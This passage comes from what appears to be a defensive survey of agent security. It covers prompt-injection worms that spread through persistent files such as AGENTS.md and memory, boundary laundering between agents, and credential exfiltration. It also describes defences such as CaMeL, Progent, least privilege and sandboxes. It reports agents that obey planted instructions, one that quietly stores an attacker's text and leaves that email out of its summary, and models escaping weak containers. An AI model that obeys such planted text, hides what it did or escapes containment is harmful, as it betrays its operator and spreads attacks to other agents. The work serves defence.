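One possible reason is the choice of models. Haiku 4.5 was not among AgentWorm's models, and it may be better than they are at applying a warning, although it was easy to infect without one. Warnings can affect models differently. In an older experiment, *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, one of which received an order meant to cause an explosion. Without a defence, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo both avoided the explosion in 86% of 36 simulations. Adding the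 same written instruction to watch for such attacks raised the rate to 100% for GPT-4 Turbo but lowered it to 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Posing as routine setup may also have helped AgentWorm get past the rules, since skill attacks still succeeded half the time under Level 3. But disguise can't explain the whole difference, because the warning in *Mind Viruses* stopped even messages that posed as routine maintenance.

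The wording of the rules may matter more. None of AgentWorm's three levels mentions requests to pass something on. Levels 1 and 2 leave the agent to work out which content is untrusted, and an attacker can mislead it by sounding official. The paragraph in *Mind Viruses* describes a sign that the agent can find in the message itself. Neither team tested the other's wording, so this explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by giving the *Mind Viruses* paragraph to AgentWorm's victims.

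*AgentWorm* gives a different explanation, based on reading records of the failures. Once the worm is in AGENTS.md, the protective rule and the worm's instructions are in the same trusted file. The model gives them equal authority and tends to follow whichever sets out more concrete steps. This could explain why an infected agent runs and spreads the worm despite the rule, but not why the agent let the worm into the file when only the rule was there. The published rates cover the whole cycle, so they don't show how often the rules failed before the worm entered the file and how often after.

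### Instructions already in memory

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after the edit. They planted malicious instructions in the persistent files of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. They ran ten trials for each combination of model and instruction.

When instructed to add code that exposed the operator's private login key, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 80% of trials and GPT-5.2 in 30%. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did, but they did much worse when the instruction looked ordinary. Opus 4.7 installed an outdated software package with known security holes in 90% of trials, and GPT-5.5 did so in 80%. GPT-5.2 never installed it, but not because it saw the danger. In one case it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md and left the installation to the user.

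A model can also recognise an attack without removing it. In a longer test with repeated tasks, Opus 4.7 always refused to expose the key but never removed the instruction from the file. If the operator later switches to a cheaper model, that model will load the same instruction and may obey it. Haiku 4.5 obeyed more often as tasks were repeated, in 60% of first tasks and all later ones, apparently because the project already contained the harmful code from the first task.

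Gadgil and colleagues also report that it was hard to make the agents overwrite their memory with outside content. If this held generally, a warning would rarely conflict with a planted instruction. But the finding comes from early attempts for which they give no success rate, and two other studies from 2026 weaken it.

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) hid instructions in documents that a user then gave to an agent with an unrelated question. The agents saved the instructions to memory in 73.7% of trials on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code. The models may account for much of the disagreement, since Huang and colleagues ran both frameworks on DeepSeek and Qwen models. Success on OpenClaw also varied by format, from 99% of trials with plain text to 67% with PDFs and 55% with images. The researchers suggest that agents are more suspicious of content they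 have to open with a tool. Messages from other agents often arrive through a tool, so the lower rates may be a better guide to the risk from a channel between agents.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) documents a run of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, one of the models that had resisted AI supremacy. The user asked for a summary of four unread emails, one of which came from an attacker but looked like the user's own note. The agent wrote the attacker's text into its permanent profile of the user and left that email out of the summary, so nothing in the chat looked wrong. One run doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a capable model can store an attacker's text without telling the operator.

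Huang and colleagues also tested a written defence aimed at their attack. In many settings it reduced the number of instructions that reached memory, but it gave little protection once an instruction was there. An operator who adds a warning after an agent has joined a public forum should therefore check the persistent files first, because they may already contain the instructions the warning is meant to stop.

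### What a warning can guarantee

A warning can make infection much less likely, and the *Mind Viruses* result is strong enough to justify adding one. But like OpenClaw's boundary markers, a warning is only more text in the model's input, so it can't guarantee that an agent will refuse. Its success against 150 messages on one model doesn't establish that it will work on other models or against other messages.

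A stricter warning can also make agents less useful to each other. Peigné and colleagues measured this by sending their agents odd but harmless requests. The agents accepted 87% of them without a defence, 52% after an instruction to watch for attacks, and 61% after an instruction to resist attacks actively. The two instructions raised the share of simulations without an explosion from 77% to 87% and 88% respectively, so the agents became much less cooperative for a modest gain in safety.

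The same researchers mostly avoided this problem by giving agents a false memory of having handled an attack safely. The more active version of this memory raised the safe share to 90%, and the agents still accepted 88% of harmless requests. The tests used OpenAI models from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones, but the problem could easily recur. For example, an agent that applied the *Mind Viruses* warning literally would refuse a coordinator's request to adopt a new date format and tell other agents, because it is a request to do something and pass it on.

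Operators therefore have to test a warning on the model they use, with harmless requests as well as attacks, and repeat the test when they change models. To be certain that no message can change AGENTS.md, they have to remove the agent's permission to write to it.

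## What does least privilege mean for an AI agent?

Removing an agent's permission to write to AGENTS.md is one application of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight principles for designing secure systems and applied it to users as well as programs. Their main reason was that a program with few privileges can do little damage when something goes wrong.

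A missing permission limits an agent whatever the model has read, unlike a written warning. An agent that can't send email can't be persuaded by a stranger to send one, but it also can't send email for its operator. Much of the research on this subject tries to reduce that loss of usefulness.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it the right to write to any file there, and the billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found them sufficient, and let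 it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority. Tymshare had authorised it to write statistics, and the customer had authorised it to write debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using. His solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use a particular object. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and he had no ticket for the billing file.

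Like the compiler, an agent that reads strangers' messages takes in text from people who don't have the authority it holds, which in the agent's case is its operator's. When the prankster's post led Marta's agent to add a reminder to her calendar, the calendar service checked the agent's rights and allowed the change, just as Tymshare's operating system had done with the compiler.

The agent's case is harder to fix, though. The compiler took only a file name from the customer, while an agent may take the whole action from a stranger's text. Hardy's solution also relied on a programmer who decided in advance which ticket the compiler would use at each step. In an agent, the model makes that choice after reading the stranger's text. If it holds tickets for both the forum and the mailbox, a forum post can lead it to use the mailbox ticket. The designer therefore has to withhold that ticket while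 the agent reads the forum, or let something other than the model exposed to the forum text choose the action.

### Smaller permissions

The simplest measure is to give the agent its own accounts. Marta could share her calendar with a separate account for the agent instead of letting it log in as her. The calendar service could then give the two accounts different rights and record which one made each change. Marta could also lock the agent out without changing her own password.

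The agent's credentials can also be narrow and short-lived. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose credentials that cover a single task, expire when it ends, and stop working at once if a monitoring system finds that an attacker has taken over the agent. Short-lived credentials would have helped some of the Moltbook agents that sent each other API keys in private messages, because an expired key would have been useless to anyone who read the exposed database. They help less against prompt injection, because the attacker gets the agent to misuse a credential that is still valid.

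Reading and writing should be separate permissions. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) built worms for three unnamed open-source agent frameworks. On one framework, they tested the worm with different permissions switched off. When the agent couldn't write files, the worm still spread through messages but didn't stay in the agent's files. When the agent couldn't send messages, the worm stayed in the files but didn't spread. Only removing both permissions prevented both outcomes, and that left the agent unable to do its ordinary work. Zha and Wang report only whether each stage succeeded, so the test doesn't show how much a partial restriction slows a worm.

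The operator can make files such as AGENTS.md and SOUL.md read-only for the agent and edit them from another account. The agent then can't record a new preference itself, but it can suggest a line for the operator to paste in. Read-only access doesn't work for every persistent file. Across the three frameworks, Zha and Wang found 31 writable files or similar stores whose contents reach the model. Agents obeyed planted text most often when the framework presented it as part of the user's turn, as it did with the task lists for scheduled work. An agent has to update its task list, so the operator can't make the list read-only.

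Authority should also shrink when one agent delegates to another. In one of Zha and Wang's tests, an infected agent with few permissions sent a message to an agent that could run shell commands. The second agent became a confused deputy, carrying out the attacker's instructions with its own, greater permissions. Budzyn and colleagues point out that this can happen without an attacker, if an agent misunderstands a harmless request and passes an unsafe task to a more powerful agent.

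When one agent delegates a task to another, a strict rule would give the task only the permissions that both agents have. If the first agent can read the calendar and the second can read and change it, then while working for the first, the second can only read it. But people often set up a specialist agent because it can do things the others can't, and under this rule the operator would have to separately authorise each task that needs those extra permissions.

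### Meta's Rule of Two

A designer can limit each permission and still end up with a dangerous combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for data theft into a design rule that also covers other harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] it processes input that may be untrustworthy;
- [B] it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
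- [C] it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the inbox to an attacker. The designer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without real data. Removing C means letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. An agent can also change which of the three it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

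The rule is easy to apply in theory, but Meta gives no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how many useful tasks it rules out. The rule also allows an agent to read and post on a forum if it holds no private data, because that agent has only A and C. Its operator may be safe, but the agent can still pass a worm on to agents that do hold private data.

The other gap is that Meta treats a new session as a fresh start because the model's input is empty again, but OpenClaw reloads persistent files when a session starts. An agent could store a stranger's text while reading the forum and load it again in a later session with access to mail. That later session would appear to have only B and C, but the stored text would give it A as well.

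### CaMeL: one model reads, another acts

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, tries to let an agent keep all three properties. It builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, in which the model that chooses the actions never sees the strangers' text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

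1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the channel's messages in a variable, which the planning model can't see.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, receives the messages and returns Bob's address. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
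4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. One policy might forbid sending messages to an address that came from an untrusted source.

An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote it without seeing the post. But he can still trick the reading model into returning his own address as Bob's. Only the policies in the last step can stop that. Without them, CaMeL protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use.

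In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this more limited protection, with no policies switched on. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing prompt injection, by dividing its tools among specialised agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it. Most of the improvement came from two older models. The success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may do worse against attackers who adapt to it.

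CaMeL made the agents considerably less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the planning model had to settle the whole plan before seeing any data, so the agent couldn't add a step if a document turned out to require one.

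Other estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original tests as showing comparable task performance. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% on newly generated cases, but the agent scored only 27.5% for usefulness. PromptArmor, which uses a model to screen incoming text, let through 7.5% of attacks and scored 90% for usefulness. These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor, which could be chance, but the difference in usefulness is much too large to be chance.

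CaMeL can also waste work, because it checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant action. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to check the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps the possible paths through the program and looks for one that breaks a rule, for example by isolating a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model to fix. Rejecting a bad plan therefore takes less work, but an agent still can't change its plan in response to what it reads.

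### How instructions cross between agents

The attacks that still succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test all exploited delegation. In one demonstration, a user asked a coordinator to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. The coordinator asked a database agent for the records, had its reading model summarise them, and asked a notification agent to send the summary. An attacker had hidden in the database an instruction to email the records to an outside address.

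CaMeL worked as intended in the first two agents, whose planning models never saw the hidden instruction. But the coordinator included the summary, which contained that instruction, in its request to the notification agent. An agent's planning model treats its user's request as trusted, and the notification agent's user was the coordinator. The notification agent's planning model therefore processed the attacker's instruction as part of the request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

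Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends the request and the data separately. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the request, and the receiving agent's planning model receives only the request. With this change, no attack succeeded on any model. Completion of maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

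The solution covers agents in a hierarchy, where each agent has one superior whose requests it can trust. A forum has no such hierarchy. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that the same principle could apply to agents that communicate as equals, so that text never becomes more trusted by passing from one agent to another, but they leave the design for later work.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

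Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the same model read and act, but checks every tool call before it runs. Its policies are rules about tools and their arguments. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, following another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, that a system should refuse access by default. No language model takes part in the check, so persuasive text can't affect it.

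A language model does write the policy, however, because nobody could write one by hand for every request. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to find that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be sent to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes also allowing the agent to read mail and send Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts the Slack messages to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, and this might trick the model into proposing permission to send email as well.

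Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to separate safe policy changes from risky ones. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool call that the current policy *P* forbids. This condition is written *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* allows. Narrowing the Slack rule passes this test, but adding a tool fails it and needs approval, whether the request came from Alice's email or the attacker's.

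On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. These tests used GPT-4o and approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so most of the protection came from the policies the model wrote rather than from anyone refusing its requests. Even a policy that the model wrote at the start and never updated reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

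Progent also did well against attackers who adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite injections, using only information about which ones had worked. Five defences had stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent held up against the rewritten ones. Attack success against PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injections, rose from zero to 28%. This makes sense because new wording can get an injection past a filter but doesn't change which tool calls a policy allows.

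An attack can still succeed if it needs only permissions the task already has. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, along with attacks on the text an agent produces. On a forum, for example, an agent with permission to post can spread a worm by posting. A policy could stop the worm from editing AGENTS.md, but it would be hard to write a rule that separates malicious posts from normal ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people easily make mistakes when writing policies by hand.

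### Losing permissions after reading

Both CaMeL and Progent concentrate on the current task. A worm can wait, however, and act days later when the agent reloads a file. Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, is designed to break this delayed sequence. In their notation, a worm needs

*W*(*f*) ≺ *R*(*f*) ≺ *A*,

where *W*(*f*) writes a stranger's text into a file *f*, *R*(*f*) later loads the file into the model's input, *A* is a high-risk action such as sending a message or running a command, and ≺ means "happens before". RTW-A breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of file.

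The agent can never write to core configuration files. An administrator changes them through a separate, trusted process. For ordinary files, the runtime (the program around the model) tracks where the text came from. Once an agent has read untrusted content, the runtime marks every file the agent writes as tainted. It refuses to load a tainted file into the model's input while the agent holds high-risk permissions. Other programs can still check or compile the file, as long as they don't show its contents to the model.

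Long-term memory works differently because it is of little use if the agent can't reload it. New notes go into a holding area that never loads automatically. The runtime moves a note into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format and passes checks on its source, scope, authority and expiry date. A note of Bob's birthday could pass, but a general instruction about future behaviour would not.

These rules don't cover a malicious post the agent is reading for the first time. The agent therefore loses its high-risk permissions as soon as it reads untrusted content. It can still summarise, sort and analyse, but risky actions are blocked or need approval until the operator clears the session or the content passes an outside safety check.

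Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules. The proof assumes that the runtime checks every relevant read and action, that files never lose their labels, that the runtime can initially distinguish verified clean files from outside or user-provided ones, and that the model can't remove a label itself. The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. An agent with a shell can use a script to open a file without the runtime detecting it, so the operating system or a sandbox may have to enforce the rules. The guarantee is also weaker if a person can approve risky actions, because that person may approve the worm's actions.

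In tests on one of the three frameworks, the defence blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued without disruption, but give no figures for how many tasks the agents completed. A lack of disruption would be surprising for an agent on a forum, because replying to a post means sending a message after reading untrusted content, which the rules restrict. Under a strict version of the rules, an agent could read Moltbook but would need approval for every reply.

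### One assistant or two?

Suppose Marta expands her agent's job so that it handles her mail and calendar, runs commands on her computer, and visits Moltbook, all under her own logins. An attacker who steers the agent through a hostile post can use any of these permissions.

Marta could instead divide the work between two agents. A forum agent has its own Moltbook account and computer, with no access to her mail, calendar or shell. Its instructions are read-only, and the system deletes its notes after each visit. An office agent can use the mail, calendar and shell but can't open the forum. Marta blocks messages between the two agents. After each visit, the forum agent writes a short report for her to read.

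The table lists what a hostile forum post could reach in each case.

| Target | One agent with all rights | Two separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read all messages, send mail as Marta, use password-reset emails to enter her other accounts | Nothing |
| Calendar | Read, change and delete entries | Nothing |
| Shell | Run programs, copy or delete files, steal stored passwords | Nothing |
| Persistent files | Change AGENTS.md, so that the attack returns in later sessions | The forum agent's notes, until the visit ends |
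| Moltbook account | Post in the agent's name and pass the attack on | The same |
| Marta's own decisions | Mislead her through a false summary | The same, through the report |

The division protects almost everything Marta owns but does little for other forum members, because the forum agent can still spread a worm during its visit. Marta could reduce that risk by letting the agent read but not post, or by approving its posts herself.

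It is also less convenient, because Marta can no longer ask one assistant to tell the people in a forum thread when she is free. If she let the office agent read the reports directly, a hostile post could reach it as a message from a trusted colleague, as in boundary laundering. Passing on only fixed fields, such as an event's date and time, would be safer. An attacker could still supply a false date but would have no room to add an instruction.

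The office agent still needs protection from email, since strangers can write to Marta too. The agent has all three of Meta's properties, so under the Rule of Two it needs supervision. Marta could let it write drafts but not send them, and give it a shell that can't reach her passwords. Outgoing mail would still need checking even if the agent ran in a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox allows email, an injection can still send private data out in a message that looks normal.

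### What if the task isn't known in advance?

Marta can plan the forum agent's permissions because each visit needs the same few. The permissions for many other requests are harder to predict. If she asks the office agent to deal with whatever her accountant's email requires, neither she nor the agent can tell which permissions the task needs until the agent opens the email.

Such requests are also the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues divided tasks into three groups by how much the user specified. In the first, the user specified everything. In the second, the user named the action but left the details to a document, and in the third, the user left even the action to the document. Attacks succeeded much more often in the third group, where the agent is supposed to follow instructions in the document. Ma and colleagues add that people typically leave at least some details open.

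Progent starts an agent with few permissions and requests more when the task turns out to need them. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often a person would be interrupted, because it is a share of updates rather than tasks. Open-ended requests would probably need more expansions than benchmark tasks do.

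The person also has to judge whether a request is legitimate, which the solver can't do. Alice's to-do list and the attacker's injection both arrived by email, and both led to a request for more permissions. The reviewers who reduced attack success to zero followed strict rules, such as never allowing payments to unrestricted recipients, but people who approve many requests get tired and may become less careful.

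Sometimes no operator is available to approve a new permission. Meta acknowledges that its rule is a poor fit for agents that work in the background, including those that visit a forum on a schedule. The operator can set the agent's system to refuse all requests for additional permissions, which was the safest of the fully automatic settings that Shi and colleagues tested, and leave unfinished tasks until they return. This restricts a forum agent only slightly, because the permissions it needs are predictable. Open-ended requests usually come from an operator at the keyboard, who can also answer a question about permissions.

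## What does a sandbox stop, and what passes through it?

Permissions like the ones Marta gave her two agents work only if something other than the model enforces them. Her calendar service can refuse changes from a read-only account. On her computer, though, a shell command normally runs with all the rights of whoever started it, so the office agent's shell could open any file that Marta can. Checking the agent's tool calls doesn't fully solve this, because one permitted call can start a script that opens files and network connections without making another call. A sandbox applies its limits to the script as well.

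### Four kinds of boundary

To open a file or network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the computer's own kernel the agent's programs can still reach. A flaw in that part may let the programs escape. The table lists four kinds of sandbox, from least to most separated. The start-up times come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026).

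| Kind | What it shares with the host computer | Start-up time | Agent product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on one process | The kernel, plus any files and addresses the rules allow | 6 to 30 ms | Claude Code |
| Container | The kernel | 300 ms | OpenClaw, if the operator turns it on |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, but only through gVisor | 200 ms | Code execution in claude.ai |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware | 100 ms | E2B |

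One kind of sandbox applies rules to a single process. The program runs on the ordinary system, and the kernel refuses any request that breaks the rules. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does this with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the rules also apply to any programs that a command starts. This kind suits agents that run dozens of short commands a minute, where a sandbox that added a third of a second to each would be noticeably slower. It can also reduce interruptions for the operator. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often once it had a sandbox.

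A container gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs, as if it had the machine to itself. But all containers on a machine share a kernel, so a kernel flaw affects them all, as Ghosh (2026) points out in *Tracekit Box*. OpenClaw uses Docker containers by default once the operator enables sandboxing, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*.

gVisor adds a second kernel between the container and the real one. It is an ordinary program that imitates the Linux kernel and handles the container's system calls itself, so the container never touches the host's kernel directly, as Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* explains. The imitation can be slower than the original or behave differently. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes the defences for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company, and estimates that gVisor makes reading files 20% to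 40% slower and adds 2 to 5 ms to each new connection. That hardly matters to an agent that waits between half a second and three seconds for each response from its model. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Its engineers write on the gVisor blog that they found and fixed compatibility problems in about 1.7% of test cases.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware. Firecracker simulates only minimal hardware, so its virtual machines start faster and leave an attacker less to exploit. E2B offers Firecracker sandboxes for agents as a cloud service. The agent product NanoClaw can run each agent in a container inside a small virtual machine (Cohen, 2026, *Run NanoClaw in Docker Sandboxes with One Command*).

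Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and found two drawbacks. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. This makes worms harder to detect, because the best evidence of an infection is on the victim's own computer. Anthropic lets administrators export logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

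More separation doesn't have to slow start-up. Firecracker, which provides more separation than Docker, started in about a third of the time in Wang and Zheng's comparison, although they were testing both against their own tool and ran Docker in a mode that needs no administrator rights. A complete sandbox service can take longer to start than the isolation mechanism alone. CodeRabbit's *LLMs Behind Bars* gives a start-up time of about 700 ms for the company's sandboxes, of which it runs 500,000 a day.

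An operator can also restore a saved sandbox instead of starting a new one. In gVisor's tests from November 2026, restoring a 2 GiB sandbox took 939 ms from disk and 71 ms if the saved copy was already in memory. A copy saved before the agent read anything gives it a clean start, but a later copy could bring back an infection from a stranger's message.

Any of these boundaries can fail. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that capable models can break out of weakly configured containers. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another even though they were supposed to be isolated, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for the evaluation organisation METR.

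But a worm like AgentWorm can spread without breaking out of the sandbox, through file edits and messages that the agent's permissions allow. Against this kind of attack, the strength of the sandbox may matter less than which parts of the agent are inside it.

### Which parts of the agent are inside?

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs in a shell. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, where separate permission rules limit them. Hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points, and connectors to other services also run outside it, without such limits. An operator who wants to leave the agent unattended therefore has to sandbox the whole Claude Code process. Otherwise, an agent steered by an attacker might use the editing tool to change a file it can't change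 through the shell.

OpenClaw's sandbox covers the shell and the file tools. The gateway, which connects the model to chat apps and persistent files, stays on the operator's computer. The operator can also mark tools as "elevated", which makes them run outside the sandbox.

Another of OpenClaw's settings puts every session except the agent's main one in a sandbox. This covers group chats, where strangers are most obviously present. But if Marta asks in the main session for a summary of her email, text from strangers who have emailed her enters the one session without a sandbox.

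Anthropic originally ran all of Claude Cowork inside the virtual machine. No program outside it could grant an exception, so a persuasive message could not get permission to run a command outside. Claude Code has such a program, which decides whether to sandbox each command. After the start-up failures, Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and addresses that the code can reach. This is plausible for code, but the loop also calls other tools, which the virtual machine doesn't limit.

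### Files, network and credentials

A sandbox has to limit which files a program can use, which network addresses it can contact, and which credentials it can obtain. If it limits only the files, stolen data can still get out. Suppose Marta confines the office agent's shell to one project folder. A malicious email can no longer trick the agent into opening her private photos, but the agent has to read the project folder to do its job, and project folders typically contain passwords and API keys. Unless the sandbox also restricts the network, the agent can send those keys anywhere.

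Anthropic saw this combination in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Little about the request looked suspicious, because it came from Claude's own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, either by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or by blocking the upload.

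Limiting only the network isn't enough either, because a sandboxed program that can edit the agent's configuration can add something that later runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code session with write access to its own configuration can add hooks or connectors that run without a sandbox at the next launch. A worm that writes to AGENTS.md exploits the same delay.

Egress control limits which outside addresses a sandboxed program may contact, usually through a list of permitted addresses. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet. Its connections go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic and checks each connection against the list. In Ghosh's Tracekit Box, which runs each job in a Firecracker virtual machine without a network card, the proxy also refuses addresses on the operator's private network. If the agent requests an unlisted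 address, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

Maiti's lists depend on the agent's job. Development agents can reach the model provider, GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents can reach the model provider, Slack and Telegram. Keeping the lists current takes work because large services often change their IP addresses and developers sometimes need temporary access to a new destination.

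OpenClaw's Docker containers have no network access by default. This is the safest setting, but the agent then can't install software packages. *Docker Sandbox*, a guide to one OpenClaw setup, describes a workaround with two containers. Most commands run in a container without a network, while certain commands, such as those for GitHub, run in another that has internet access and a GitHub token. Commands in the second container can use both, so the protection depends on how carefully the operator chooses which commands run there.

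Agents often hold more credentials than their operators realise. When Maiti's company audited its agents, it found twelve API keys in one agent's shell settings. Another agent had all of its credentials in a configuration file that every program on the machine could read.

A credential proxy lets an agent use a key without holding it. The agent sends its request without the key, or with a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox checks where the request is going, adds the real key and forwards the request. In Ghosh's version, each key works only for particular addresses, and the proxy removes the key from any reply before the agent can read the reply. OpenClaw's sandbox keeps the host's stored credentials out by default. But if a skill needs a key, the documentation suggests putting it in the container's settings, where any command that runs in the container could read it.

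Maiti's claim that the proxy eliminates the whole class of credential exposure is close to true for theft of the keys it holds, since an attacker who steers the agent can't copy a key and use it from elsewhere later. But the attacker can still have the agent make requests through the proxy, which will add the key to each one. This makes the proxy another confused deputy, so it also has to restrict what the requests can do, and the operator still has to give it keys with narrow rights.

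### AgentWorm's test of OpenClaw's controls

*AgentWorm* tested two of OpenClaw's built-in controls against the worm. One restricts the shell, either by turning it off or by allowing only six commands, such as those for listing and reading files. The other is the sandbox, which in this test ran all tools in a Docker container and discarded file changes at the end of the session. The test used four of the five models from the main experiment and every combination of route and payload. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each stage succeeded.

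| Stage | No controls | Restricted shell | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (the worm's text enters AGENTS.md) | 79 | 75 | 0 |
| Execution (the payload runs after a restart) | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Propagation (the agent passes the worm on) | 76 | 70 | 0 |
| Whole cycle | 65 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting the shell cut the success rate for the whole cycle to zero, but that figure is misleading because a trial counted as a failure if only the payload was blocked. The worm still spread almost as well as before, since OpenClaw's agents edit files with a separate tool and could write it into AGENTS.md without the shell. By the 1/*p* rule, an outbreak with a spread rate of 70% can grow if each infected agent meets more than about 1.4 others.

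Even the zero result for execution may depend on the payloads tested. *AgentWorm* first describes the payload that fetches remote orders as working without the shell, but later explains that the restriction stopped it because it used a shell command. The researchers acknowledge that a payload that needs no shell would get past the restriction. An agent with access to email or a calendar can do a lot of harm without running shell commands.

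The sandbox cut all three stages to zero, both alone and together with the restricted shell. It did much better than any of the written rules, but few operators use a sandbox.

### How far does the zero hold?

If the container discards every change, AGENTS.md stays as it was, however thoroughly the attacker has persuaded the model. *AgentWorm* calls this a "structural guarantee", which is fair within the tested design. The trials alone are weaker evidence, because each combination of route and payload had only five per model, or twenty across the four models. Twenty failures in a row would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Still, running more trials would be less useful to an operator than checking whether their own sandbox also discards every change.

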